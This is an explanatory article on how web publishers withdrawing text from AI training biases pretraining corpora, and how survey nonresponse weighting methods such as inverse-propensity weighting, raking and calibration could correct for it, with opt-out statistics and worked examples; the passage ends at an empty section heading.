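# Correcting selection bias in pretraining corpora with survey nonresponse weighting

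## Withdrawn web text as survey nonresponse

A large language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a pretraining corpus, a body of text drawn largely from the public web. Since 2023, a growing number of site owners have withdrawn their pages from this use, and their sites are not a random sample of the web. Survey statisticians have long dealt with a similar problem, since some of the people they approach never answer, and those people differ from the ones who do. Statisticians usually correct for this by giving extra weight to the respondents who most resemble the missing people. Whether the same correction works for training text depends on how developers assemble a corpus and what is missing from it.

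### From web page to corpus

Developers start with a crawl, in which a program follows links between pages and stores what it finds. Many rely on Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that has stored hundreds of billions of pages since 2008 and publishes snapshots about once a month. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited three popular open corpora derived from this archive. C4 uses a single snapshot from April 2019 and covers 15.9 million sites. RefinedWeb uses snapshots from 2008 to February 2023 and covers 33.2 million, and Dolma uses snapshots from May 2020 to June 2023 and covers 45.2 million. Only 10.1 million sites appear in all three, so the corpora cover different parts of the web even before anyone opts out.

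Next, extraction software strips out menus, advertising and page code, leaving the running text. Filters then remove duplicates, low-quality text and personal details such as addresses. Finally, developers mix the corpus by deciding what share of the training tokens to take from each domain, meaning a group of documents with a common source or topic, such as news or computer code. Researchers call this step domain reweighting.

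A site's text can drop out at any of these steps. The crawler may never find a link to the site, or the site may refuse it access. *PRITES* (Huang and Lam, 2025), a framework for judging the quality of scraped data, distinguishes the static parts of a page from the dynamic parts that load only when a browser displays it. A crawler that saves only the static page loses the dynamic parts. A quality filter may discard a chatty forum, and a developer may give a whole domain a share of zero. Refusal is the only one of these losses that the site chooses. The others result from the developer's methods and resemble a survey agency's editing rules more than nonresponse.

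### How a site withdraws

The most common tool is robots.txt, a plain text file in which a site lists the pages that each crawler may fetch. The file identifies crawlers by name, so a site can admit Google's search crawler and shut out OpenAI's GPTBot or Common Crawl's CCBot. It can't block a crawler that ignores it, but it carries some legal weight in Europe. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) explains that EU copyright law permits text and data mining unless the rightholder has reserved that use in machine-readable form, and that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect such reservations.

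Terms of service are the written conditions a site publishes for its visitors. They can forbid particular uses, such as training a competing product, which a conventional robots.txt file cannot do. Longpre and colleagues note that most crawlers do not follow these terms, though the terms may help a site owner in court.

Network blocking is harder for crawlers to ignore. The site's server, or a company that delivers its pages, refuses requests from certain internet addresses or named crawlers. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) groups it with paywalls as an active measure, unlike robots.txt and terms of service, which only declare a preference. Blocking leaves no trace in the files researchers usually collect, so counts of withdrawn sites based on robots.txt are probably too low.

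On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would honour a newer robots.txt signal that applies only to AI training. A crawler that respects it still downloads the page (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*). None of the three companies was honouring it at the start of November, but Microsoft will begin on 1 February 2027 and Google plans to follow early that year (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). If the signal becomes widely used, developers will hold a lot of text that they have agreed not to train on. They could then know the length, language and topic of a page missing from the corpus, which is more than a survey interviewer usually knows about someone who refuses to take part.

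### Later crawls and old snapshots

Suppose a newspaper blocks CCBot in its robots.txt in August 2023. Common Crawl stops fetching the paper's articles, but earlier snapshots stay unchanged, so a corpus that draws on them still contains the paper's older reporting.

Some developers remove previously crawled text if its site later disallows AI crawlers. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, did this with FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages from Common Crawl. They checked robots.txt files from January 2025 and dropped every document whose site disallowed AI crawlers by then, which removed 8% of the tokens. *Apertus* (2025) describes how the developers of Apertus, an open Swiss language model, applied current robots.txt files to all their web data from 2013 to 2024. They kept the text where they could find no robots.txt. Neither method changes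 a model that has already been trained. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) notes that opting out has no effect once a developer has trained on a work.

An opt-out that applies only to later crawls resembles attrition in a panel survey, where the same people answer every year until some of them stop. Their early answers remain, but the missing data accumulate over time. Retroactive removal resembles a participant asking the survey agency to delete all their past answers. In both cases the developer has seen some of the missing site's text at some point, which may help with correction, although what a newspaper published in 2019 may not reflect what it publishes now.

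Data can also be lost without anyone deciding to withdraw it. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, studied CommonPool, a collection of image-caption pairs whose curators publish only the captions and image URLs, so users have to download the images themselves. In a subset of 128 million pairs, the researchers could still download 98.3 million.

### The survey terms and their counterparts

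| Survey term | Meaning in a survey | Counterpart in a corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | Everyone the statisticians want to describe | All the texts that the weighted corpus should represent |
| Sampling frame | The list from which they draw a sample | A list of known sites, such as the index of a crawl archive |
| Respondent | A person or organisation that answers | A site whose text remains available |
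| Nonrespondent | A person or organisation that supplies no answers at all | A site that supplies no text |
| Auxiliary information | Facts about respondents and nonrespondents alike, or totals for the whole population | Language, popularity rank, hosting platform, topics in old snapshots |
| Response propensity | The probability that someone with given characteristics answers | The probability that a site with given characteristics stays available |
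| Weight | How many members of the population a respondent stands for | How many sites, or how much text, a remaining site stands for |

For example, suppose a frame lists 200 Polish health sites, and 150 of them still allow training. The response propensity for this kind of site is 150/200, or 0.75. The weight is one divided by the propensity, about 1.33, so each remaining site represents itself and a third of a missing one.

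The table covers unit nonresponse, where a unit supplies nothing. Survey statisticians treat this separately from item nonresponse, where someone answers most questions but skips, for example, the one about income. Agencies usually weight for unit nonresponse and fill in plausible values for item nonresponse (Dagdoug and Haziza, 2026, *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling*). A site produces the equivalent of item nonresponse when it closes some directories to crawlers and leaves others open. In the published example of the new shared signal, a site refuses training on everything except its press kit.

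The sampling frame is a harder problem. Survey statisticians draw up their list before anyone refuses, so they can count the refusals. A web frame often comes from a crawl, and a site that refuses the crawler may never get onto the list. Lawenda measured this effect in Slovakia, where the national registry publishes every address under .sk. Using a random sample of 10,000 of these addresses as a benchmark, he found that lists from Common Crawl miss about a third of Slovak opt-outs because they leave out sites that block its crawler. Statisticians would call this undercoverage, and it is harder to deal with than refusal because a unit outside the frame has no chance of selection and leaves no record of its absence.

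Even so, the comparison has precedents. Huang and Lam report that many statisticians have likened indexing web pages to drawing up a sampling frame and retrieving pages to sampling from it, and they cite a description of internet data sources as "imperfect web surveys". They also warn that an index of addresses is not always a register of the population, partly because the population can be hard to define.

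### Three kinds of missingness

How well weighting works depends on why the answers are missing. The standard classification of these reasons goes back to a 1976 paper by the statistician Donald Rubin.

Data are missing completely at random when a unit's chance of being missing does not depend on its characteristics. A server that is down for an hour when the crawler visits is close to this case. The remaining sites are then a smaller but representative sample of the whole, so the corpus needs no weights. Deliberately withdrawn text is rarely missing completely at random.

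Despite the name, data are "missing at random" when the chance of being missing varies between units, but only with characteristics that the auxiliary information captures. Shoptet, an e-commerce platform that many Czech and Slovak shops use, is a plausible example. In late summer 2026 it began adding a refusal of AI training to its shops' robots.txt files by default, and Lawenda found the refusal on about 60% of them. Shops on Shoptet are therefore much more likely to be missing than other shops. If the owners who kept the default write the same sort of product descriptions as those who changed it, then platform is the only auxiliary information a statistician needs, and the remaining Shoptet shops can represent the missing ones.

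Nonresponse is nonignorable when it depends on the missing content, even among units with similar auxiliary information. For example, two regional news sites might have the same language, size and popularity. One employs reporters to cover council meetings, and it blocks AI crawlers because its text is worth money. The other rewrites agency copy and has no reason to block them. A weighting scheme that uses only language, topic, size and popularity will give the second site's rewritten agency copy more weight to compensate for the first site's absence.

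Which of these last two cases applies depends on the auxiliary information. If a developer leaves the platform out of the Shoptet calculation, a harmless gap becomes nonignorable. With a good measure of original reporting, the gap left by the news sites could become harmless. A developer cannot tell which case applies from the remaining text alone and needs some outside knowledge of what was withdrawn.

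### Where the analogy strains

A survey usually estimates a single quantity, such as mean household income, and statisticians can work out how far a weighted average is likely to miss it. A corpus is used to train a model that will answer questions, write code and translate, and a weight affects those abilities only through a long training process. A weight of two counts a household twice in a sum, but for a document it may mean training on the same text twice, which is different from training on the missing article. Dagdoug and Haziza observe, however, that agencies normally use one set of nonresponse weights for many variables at once. The analogy holds in that respect, since agencies also weight without a particular result in mind.

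Survey statisticians also set the chance of selection for every unit on the frame, so nonresponse is the only part of the process they have to estimate. Nobody sets these chances for a crawl. A crawler follows links and collects pages from servers that allow it access, so a site with few incoming links may be absent for reasons unrelated to consent. An estimate of the propensity to withdraw corrects at best for withdrawal, and the selection bias from the crawl itself remains.

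The response rate also depends on whether we count sites or documents, since one site can hold a few pages or many millions of documents. Suppose the web consisted of 999 blogs with a thousand posts each and one forum with a million posts. If the forum leaves, 99.9% of the sites have responded, but half of the documents are gone. Weighting by site would raise each blog's weight by a tenth of a percent and change almost nothing. Weighting by document would double each blog's weight, which would restore the corpus to its old size but replace the forum's posts with more blog posts. The real web is less extreme but still concentrated. Lee and colleagues traced about 45% of the samples in the English part of CommonPool to just 50 web addresses. Business surveys face the same problem when one firm accounts for much of an industry's output, and statisticians often respond by making a unit's chance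 of selection proportional to its size. This makes the large firm more likely to be sampled, but the firm may still not respond.

Longpre and colleagues report shares of tokens and Lawenda reports shares of sites, so their withdrawal rates are not directly comparable. The token is the more natural unit for a language model, because training consumes tokens. But withdrawal is decided site by site, and one decision often covers many writers, much as if one person had refused a survey on behalf of others. Participants in the workshop that Nottingham and Krishnan describe gave YouTube as an example of a site where authors may want different policies, which robots.txt cannot easily provide.

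Finally, when a newspaper withdraws its text, the copies that others have republished remain, whereas a person who declines an interview leaves no answers behind. Fan and colleagues searched FineWeb-Edu for documents that share a run of fifty words with pages from nytimes.com. They found that such documents made up 0.354% of the corpus before they removed the sites that had opted out, and 0.267% afterwards.

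### Four views on correction

Some argue that developers should do what survey agencies do and give more weight to the remaining text that most resembles the withdrawn text. Critics reply that weighting only repeats the remaining text and cannot restore facts or kinds of writing found only on the withdrawn sites. Others take the more practical view that a corpus need not represent any population, and that developers should choose whatever mixture produces the best-performing model. Still others think the loss is too small, or too well covered by copies and similar sources, to need much correction.

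## Which sites withdraw and how they differ from those that stay

The amount of bias to correct depends on which sites have withdrawn and how they differ from those that remain. Researchers have measured this mostly by reading robots.txt files, and their results vary widely with the sites they examine.

### How many sites withdraw

The baseline comes from Longpre and colleagues, who compared the roughly 3,950 sites that supply the most tokens to C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma with a random sample of 10,000 sites found in all three corpora. They used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to track each site's robots.txt file monthly from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted a site as restricted if it fully blocked the crawler of at least one of seven organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Common Crawl.

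Restricted sites supplied about 1% of the tokens in the three corpora in mid-2023 and 5% to 7% by April 2024. Among the largest sources, the restricted share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. The rise began just after OpenAI introduced GPTBot and Google introduced Google-Extended, a name sites can list in robots.txt to keep Google from training its Gemini models on their text.

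Later studies count sites instead of tokens. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) fetched the robots.txt files of the million most visited sites in Google Chrome's usage data for *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) classifies 202,335 sites that rank in Google's American search results. *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (AnswerIndex, 2026) is a census of the 10,000 most popular sites. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), who run a company that measures visibility in AI search, sampled the websites of young software and finance companies for *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*. Lawenda crawled every site that Common Crawl had recorded in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, and 3.4 million responded.

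| Sites examined | Date | What counts as withdrawal | Share of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 largest sources in each corpus (Longpre and colleagues) | April 2024 | Blocks at least one of seven organisations | 26.5% |
| Random sites in the corpora (Longpre and colleagues) | April 2024 | Blocks at least one of seven organisations | 3.4% |
| Thousand most visited (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | September 2025 | Blocks GPTBot | 25.2% |
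| Million most visited (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | September 2025 | Blocks GPTBot | 10.6% |
| Sites in Google results (Liu) | August 2026 | Blocks at least one of 17 AI crawlers | 10.8% |
| Startups (Mehri and colleagues) | October 2026 | Blocks at least one of seven training crawlers | 3.2% |
| Listed sites in five countries (Lawenda) | October 2026 | Any signal refusing AI training | 0.70% to 3.82% |
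| 10,000 most popular (AnswerIndex) | November 2026 | Blocks GPTBot | 16.8% |

Small counting choices can change these figures substantially. AnswerIndex first published a blocking rate of 25.2% for GPTBot because it counted 715 sites that refused requests for robots.txt as blocking every crawler. The robots.txt standard lets a crawler treat such a refusal as if there were no rules, so AnswerIndex took those sites out and the rate fell to 16.8%. Neither treatment is clearly right, since a server that refuses requests for robots.txt may also refuse requests for its pages.

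A site can also allow one developer's crawlers and bar another's. Among the largest sources in C4, sites supplying 25.9% of the tokens barred OpenAI's crawlers in April 2024, compared with 13.3% for Common Crawl's, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta's. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reports that Dow Jones, which publishes the *Journal*, began in May 2026 to disallow all bots except those on an approved list. The *Journal*'s list has more than 60 entries, including three scrapers from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal with Dow Jones's parent company, News Corp. About 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers now disallow all bots by default. Response propensity therefore depends on the developer as well as the site, and OpenAI would need different weights from a laboratory that relies on Common Crawl.

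Estimates of how many sites refuse through their terms of service vary much more. Longpre and colleagues found that sites supplying 45% to 55% of the tokens in the three corpora restrict use of their data in their terms. Lawenda searched terms pages for refusals of AI training or text and data mining, and estimates that between 0.005% and 0.092% of reachable sites have one. Much of the gap probably arises because Longpre and colleagues also count general bans on crawling and give large sites more weight. Most crawlers ignore these terms, so the robots.txt figures are a better guide to the text that is missing.

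### Popular sites and default settings

The most consistent difference between sites that withdraw and sites that stay is popularity. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that about a quarter of the thousand most visited sites block GPTBot, compared with 13.4% of the top 100,000. Lawenda found that sites on Tranco, a research ranking of popular websites, opt out between 3.6 and 13.0 times as often as unranked sites in the same country. Of the 131 German sites in the global top 10,000, 31.3% opt out, compared with 0.70% of German sites overall. The difference remained when he adjusted for country and platform.

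Popular sites also publish different content from randomly sampled ones. Longpre and colleagues paid annotators to label both samples, and half of the largest sources were news sites or periodicals, compared with 5.3% of the random sites. About a quarter of the largest sources had paywalls, compared with 1.6% of the random sites, and 53.2% carried advertising, compared with 5.4%. Most of the random sites belonged to organisations or individuals. By April 2024, restricted sites held nearly 45% of the news tokens among the largest sources, up from 3% a year earlier.

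In September 2025, over 14% of news and entertainment sites in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's sample blocked GPTBot, compared with 9.0% of education sites and 4.0% of shopping sites. About half of the blocking sites Liu identified are publishers or news sites. A developer who honours these refusals loses a larger share of news than of product pages. Weighting the remaining pages by topic could at least restore the original proportions.

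In some countries, though, shops make up most of the withdrawals. Lawenda compared robots.txt files with the templates that platforms and hosting companies issue. He counted a refusal as a default if it was in the template and the owner had to change a setting to remove it. Defaults account for 78% of Czech opt-outs and 71% of Slovak ones, but only 15% to 20% in Poland, Hungary and Germany.

Shoptet, the e-commerce platform discussed earlier, accounts for most of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs. Lawenda looked up 25 of its shops in Common Crawl's archive. On 23 of them, the refusal first appeared between the copies from mid-August and the first half of September 2026, which suggests that Shoptet changed them all in one release. He also opened a trial shop in November and found the refusal already selected. Without Shoptet's template, the opt-out rate would drop from 3.82% to 0.84% in the Czech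 Republic and from 2.94% to 0.88% in Slovakia.

Few site owners change their platform's default setting for AI crawlers. The Polish platform IdoSell blocks these crawlers by default, and 95.2% of its shops block them. Where owners have to turn blocking on themselves, at most 2.1% do. Default blocking could be useful to statisticians because it removes sites for reasons that have little to do with what each owner wrote.

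Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects other companies' web pages, has a similar influence on a larger scale. Nearly two thirds of the sites that block Google-Extended in Liu's sample use a robots.txt file that Cloudflare manages, which an owner can turn on with one click. Owners wrote the rule themselves on the other 5,400 sites, which include nearly all the large ones. According to *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026), Cloudflare later chose 15 September 2026 as the date from which it would block training crawlers by default on pages with advertising, for every newly added site whose owner does not opt out. More than a fifth of the web uses Cloudflare, so this default could keep a lot of text from new commercial sites out of training corpora without any change to their robots.txt files.

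If the opt-out rate is a share of sites, a small shop on Shoptet that blocks crawlers raises it as much as a large newspaper that blocks them to protect its income, although the newspaper's text is probably harder to replace.

### Sites missing from Common Crawl's lists

These national rates are too low, because the lists leave out many sites that block Common Crawl's crawler. In Lawenda's sample from the Slovak registry, 7,787 sites responded. The opt-out rate was 2.94% among the 2,010 sites on Common Crawl's list, 4.78% among the 5,777 that were not, and 4.30% overall. The list therefore understates the opt-out rate by about a third, as mentioned earlier.

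Sites that block CCBot account for most of the difference, making up 2.75% of the sites off the list and 0.35% of those on it. Opt-outs that do not mention CCBot are about equally common in both groups, at 2.59% and 2.03%, and that gap could be due to chance. Lawenda acknowledges that the result is nearly true by definition, so the registry's contribution is to measure how large the error is.

The list misses about 276 of the 335 sites in the sample that opt out, far more than a third, mainly because it contains only about a quarter of the Slovak sites that responded. Most of the other responding Slovak sites do not refuse anyone, and the crawler has not recorded them.

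The list is also unrepresentative of the sites that withdraw. Platform defaults produce 71% of the opt-outs on the Slovak list but only 30% in the registry sample. Cloudflare's managed file blocks CCBot, but 46 of the 47 sampled sites that use it are missing from the list. Response propensities estimated from the list would therefore reflect Shoptet's customers much more than Cloudflare's.

None of the other four registries publishes its addresses, so only Slovakia has a proper benchmark. A rougher check is possible for Poland, because Lawenda extended the Polish list with sites from older crawls and sites he found by following links. Of the sites from the summer 2026 crawls, 1.32% opt out, compared with 3.40% of those he knew only from older crawls and 7.78% of those he found through links. Older crawls can therefore supply some of the sites missing from a sampling frame based on the latest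 crawls.

### Reputable news and misinformation

Most measurements of quality concern news. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026) compared 3,369 reputable outlets with 710 misinformation sites. They used labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets for factual accuracy and political bias. Reputable outlets had high ratings for factual reporting and credibility, while misinformation sites had low ratings on both. They checked each site's robots.txt file for rules against 63 AI crawlers.

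Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable outlets and 9.1% of the misinformation sites completely disallow at least one AI crawler. Misinformation sites are also less likely to have the file, but the gap is much the same when every working site is counted: the shares are then about 58% and 7%.

In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, 23% of reputable outlets disallowed at least one AI crawler. That share rose to 50% by January 2024 and nearly 60% by May 2025, while among misinformation sites it rose only from 4.6% to 9.2%. The share of reputable outlets blocking GPTBot has stayed at about 52% since May 2024, but publishers added other crawlers to their blocklists over the following year. Blocks on ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, rose from 7% of reputable outlets to 42%, and blocks on CCBot rose from 41% to 48%.

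Reputable outlets and misinformation sites look more alike when servers enforce the refusal themselves. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each home page under a neutral name, then again as ClaudeBot and as Anthropic-AI, another name that many sites block. They counted a site as actively blocking if it answered the neutral request but refused the others. The rates for ClaudeBot were almost identical, at 24.8% of reputable outlets and 25.6% of misinformation sites. For Anthropic-AI, they were 18.0% and 10.2%.

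Of the 486 reputable outlets that blocked both names, 230 also disallowed both in robots.txt, compared with only one of the 56 misinformation sites. A study that relies only on robots.txt will therefore count many misinformation sites as open to ClaudeBot when their servers block it, and will overstate the difference between the two groups in what that crawler can collect. The test covered two names from a single location, and it doesn't show whether the site owner or a hosting company set up the block.

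Reputable outlets tend to rank higher than misinformation sites, but popularity is unlikely to explain the whole gap in their use of robots.txt. The researchers compared the Tranco ranks of the 1,908 reputable outlets and 45 misinformation sites that block an AI crawler. The two groups look similar down to about rank 10,000 and diverge after that. Of the 14 misinformation sites the researchers could reach in the top 10,000, ten place no restrictions on AI crawlers. But 45 sites is a small group, and the researchers leave the effects of an outlet's size and business model to future work.

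The labels are also limited because they rest on human judgement and mostly cover English-language outlets, and the two groups leave out everything in between. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti include some of these missing outlets in a set of 3,668 rated by the same organisation. GPTBot is blocked by 55.4% of outlets with high factual ratings, 8.4% of those with mixed ratings and 3.7% of those with low ones. This confirms the pattern of blocking in a separate crawl but does not test the ratings themselves.

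Even if the sites that withdraw differ from those that stay, the average quality of what remains may change little. Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026), in *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, followed 8,082 rated outlets until December 2025. They mostly counted blocks on crawlers that fetch pages for AI search, and left out GPTBot. Outlets with high factual ratings make up 54.5% of their sample but 85% to 97% of the blockers, depending on the AI company. They then averaged the ratings of the outlets still open to each company, giving more weight to those with more search traffic in 2022.

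By this measure, the outlets open to ChatGPT became less factual over time. Those open to Gemini barely changed, even though more outlets blocked Gemini than any other service. The Gemini result is more relevant here because nearly all of those blocks use Google-Extended, which also controls whether a site can be used for training. Traffic is a poor stand-in for tokens, but the result suggests that a count of sites is not enough to infer how the content changed.

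### Political leaning

There is less evidence about the viewpoint of the sites that withdraw than about their quality. In early 2024 *Wired* reported that over 88% of top-ranked American news outlets blocked AI training crawlers and that right-wing media were far less likely to block them than liberal media, as quoted in beSpacific's *Most Top News Sites Block AI Bots*. Two larger studies since then only partly support that account.

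Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured political leaning in two ways. The first uses ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, by which 58.0% of neutral outlets block GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. The second uses scores from earlier researchers, who matched half a million Twitter accounts to American voter records and scored each site by how many Democrats and Republicans shared its links. Among about 15,200 sites with such a score, 18.5% of those with balanced audiences block GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of those with strongly Democratic audiences and 7.0% of those with strongly Republican ones.

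Both measures show that politically centrist sites withdraw most. They differ on whether left-leaning sites withdraw more than right-leaning ones, perhaps because an outlet's editorial line may not match its readers' party. The pattern seems to be new, since in September 2022 sites with balanced audiences were about as likely to block CCBot (2.6%) as sites with partisan audiences (3.0%).

Zhou and colleagues' findings are closer to the *Wired* account. Outlets rated least biased or left of centre make up 52% of their sample but 75% to 92% of those that block. As those outlets withdrew, the average leaning of what remained open to ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service, moved to the right, though it hardly changed for Gemini. But their ratings also come from Media Bias/Fact Check, so this is not independent evidence of a difference between left and right.

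Political leaning is also hard to separate from quality. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues counted an outlet as reputable only if it had a good record for accuracy and either a rating near the political centre or a pro-science label. Some of the gap they found between reputable and misinformation sites could therefore reflect politics. The evidence also covers only rated news outlets and sites shared by American voters, so we can infer little from it about the opinions lost when a forum or a blogging platform withdraws.

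The corpora themselves provide even weaker evidence. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that sites with strongly partisan audiences supplied 27.7% of the tokens in the 2020 release of FineWeb, a filtered English corpus from Common Crawl, and 31.0% in the 2025 release. They do not claim that opt-outs caused the change. They also report much larger increases for a different pair of periods, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

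Centrist outlets may be withdrawing partly because they hope to sell their archives rather than give them away. Tani (2024), in *AI companies freeze out partisan media*, reported that OpenAI was signing licensing deals with establishment outlets from centre-left to centre-right, but not with partisan publishers such as Breitbart News. Such deals also give the buyer some of the text missing from free crawls. In 2025 Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde* allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked others, so a developer that can afford such deals loses less centrist text than one that relies on free crawling.

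## The case for weighting the text that remains

A developer who trains on the remaining text without adjustment gives every remaining site a weight of one. A survey statistician would see this as assuming that the remaining sites represent the full set, which the developer has good reason to doubt because the sites that withdraw differ from those that stay.

Weighting, the statistician's alternative, requires some auxiliary information but not the missing text. In *weightflow*, Ferreira (2026) applied the usual sequence of adjustments to Uruguay's 2019 household survey and compared the results with a known poverty rate. Each adjustment moved the estimate closer to the true figure.

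### Why the weights recover the mean

Take a population of N sites and let yᵢ be some property of site i, for example 1 if it publishes misinformation and 0 if it does not. We want the mean of y over all N sites. Let rᵢ be 1 if the site remains and 0 if it has withdrawn, and let xᵢ be the auxiliary information about it. The site's response propensity is p(xᵢ). The inverse-propensity estimate divides each remaining site's y by its propensity, adds up the results and divides by N:

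estimate = (1/N) × Σ rᵢyᵢ / p(xᵢ)

The sum can run over all N sites because the withdrawn ones have r = 0 and drop out. To see why the estimate is right on average, Dagdoug and Haziza treat each site's x and y as fixed and only r as random. Site i then contributes yᵢ/p(xᵢ) if it remains and nothing if it leaves, so its expected contribution is

P(rᵢ = 1 | xᵢ, yᵢ) × yᵢ / p(xᵢ)

If the text is missing at random, a site's chance of remaining depends only on x, so the first factor is p(xᵢ). It cancels with the p(xᵢ) in the denominator and leaves yᵢ. Summing over all sites and dividing by N gives the population mean.

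The cancellation also requires p(xᵢ) to be above zero, the overlap condition. If a kind of site always withdraws, it never appears in the sum, and weighting the other sites cannot replace it. Critics of weighting focus on these two assumptions.

The same weights work for every property of the text. Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, write the error of a weighted mean as a covariance across the population between y, the property being measured, and a second quantity that equals the weight for sites that remain and zero for sites that have left. Weighting by 1/p, where p is a site's probability of remaining, makes the second quantity equal, on average, for every site, so its covariance with any y is zero on average. A developer could therefore compute one set of weights without deciding which property of the corpus matters most.

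If N is unknown, statisticians divide by the sum of the weights instead, which gives the Hájek estimator. This suits a training corpus, where the developer usually fixes the number of tokens in advance and only the relative weights matter.

Small propensities make the estimate less stable. In Dagdoug and Haziza's variance formula, nonresponse adds an amount for each site that is proportional to (1 − p)/p, where p is the site's probability of remaining. This factor is 1 when p is 0.5 and 99 when p is 0.01.

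### Estimating the propensities

Nobody knows the true propensities, so statisticians estimate them. The simplest way is to sort sites into weighting classes and use the share of each class that remains as the estimate, as in the earlier example of the Polish health sites. The developer needs to know nothing about a withdrawn site except its class.

Classes become too small when there are many characteristics. A developer with 20 topics, 30 languages and six levels of popularity would have 3,600 classes, and many would contain only a few sites. A propensity model avoids this by estimating the effect of each characteristic from all the sites. The usual model is logistic regression, which gives every site a score and converts it to a propensity of 1/(1 + e^−score). The weight is the inverse of the propensity, 1 + e^−score.

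Suppose the fitted model starts every site at 2.2, then subtracts 1.5 if it is a news site and 1.0 if it is among the 10,000 most popular. An obscure shop's site scores 2.2 and gets a weight of 1.11. An obscure news site scores 0.7 and gets 1.50, while a popular news site scores −0.3 and gets 2.35. The developer needs to know every characteristic in the model for withdrawn sites as well as remaining ones.

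Ferreira's software can replace the logistic regression with decision trees or other machine learning methods. These can overfit, which inflates the weights. Cross-fitting reduces this by splitting the units into groups and predicting each group's propensities from a model trained on the others. Members of a household stay in the same group so the model cannot use one person's answer to predict a relative's. Shops that share a platform's default robots.txt file would also need to be kept together.

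Statisticians often use the fitted propensities only to sort units into, say, five classes, and then weight using the actual response rate in each class. This loses some detail but limits the damage from a poor model.

### Matching known totals

A developer who knows little about individual withdrawn sites may still know how many sites of each kind the whole population contains. Post-stratification uses these counts to weight the remaining sites. If the population has 600 German news sites and 400 remain, each of the 400 gets a weight of 1.5. The method requires the characteristics of the remaining sites and a population total for every combination of characteristics, or cell.

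Such totals exist for parts of the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, deliberately including extra pages from heavily linked sites. They divided the pages into cells by language, text length, top-level domain (such as .com or .gov) and the site's position in the web's network of links. They then weighted each cell by its number of pages to estimate how common AI-generated text was across all the eligible pages.

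The counts describe the web, but a developer could use similar counts to weight a corpus. These counts come from Common Crawl, so they leave out sites that block its crawler. But the series begins in January 2019, before refusals rose, and totals from that period would include many sites that have since left the crawl. A corpus weighted to those totals would resemble an older web.

Raking is useful when the developer knows the total for each characteristic but not for each combination. It adjusts the weights to match one set of totals, then the next, and repeats until the weights match all of them. Suppose 800 of 1,000 sites remain. The developer knows that the original 1,000 included 600 English sites and 400 in other languages, and that 350 were news sites.

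| Step | English news | English other | Non-English news | Non-English other | All English | All news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining sites | 100 | 400 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 200 |
| Round 1: match language | 120.0 | 480.0 | 133.3 | 266.7 | 600.0 | 253.3 |
| Round 1: match topic | 165.8 | 417.9 | 184.2 | 232.1 | 583.6 | 350.0 |
| Round 2: match language | 170.4 | 429.6 | 177.0 | 223.0 | 600.0 | 347.4 |
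| Round 2: match topic | 171.7 | 427.9 | 178.3 | 222.1 | 599.6 | 350.0 |
| Target | | | | | 600 | 350 |

The first step multiplies the English cells by 600/500 and the non-English cells by 400/300. The second step multiplies the news cells by 350/253.3 and the other cells by 650/746.7, which slightly changes the language totals. After two rounds, the English total is within half a site of its target. Dividing the final figures by the first row gives weights of 1.72 for English news sites, 1.78 for non-English news sites, 1.07 for other English sites and 1.11 for other non-English sites.

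Raking cannot recover a relationship between language and topic that the remaining sites no longer show. If the full population had contained 200 English news sites and 150 in other languages, both totals would be the same, but raking would still estimate about 172 English news sites. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* provides a real case.

The 2026 paper compares a collection of AI-generated personal profiles with official population figures. Raking on three characteristics reduced the distance between the two joint distributions from 0.0181 to 0.0073. The joint distributions still differed, even though each characteristic matched its official total almost exactly.

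Post-stratification and raking are special cases of calibration, a method that the statisticians Jean-Claude Deville and Carl-Erik Särndal set out in 1992. Calibration adjusts the initial weights as little as possible to make the weighted sample reproduce the known totals. These totals can be counts of sites or quantities such as pages or tokens.

Suppose the full population had four sites with 9 million pages in total, and the three remaining sites hold 1, 2 and 3 million pages. We start by giving each remaining site a weight of one, then find the weights that match both totals with the smallest sum of squared changes. These weights are 0.83, 1.33 and 1.83. They add up to four sites, and the weighted page counts add up to 9 million.

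If the population had 11 million pages instead, the same calculation would give the smallest site a weight of −0.17, which makes little sense as an amount of training text. A different measure of change, which Ferreira calls the exponential distance, keeps every weight positive and gives 0.15, 0.69 and 3.15. Statisticians can also set upper and lower limits on the weights, or accept small errors in the totals to get steadier weights.

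### Adding a prediction of the outcome

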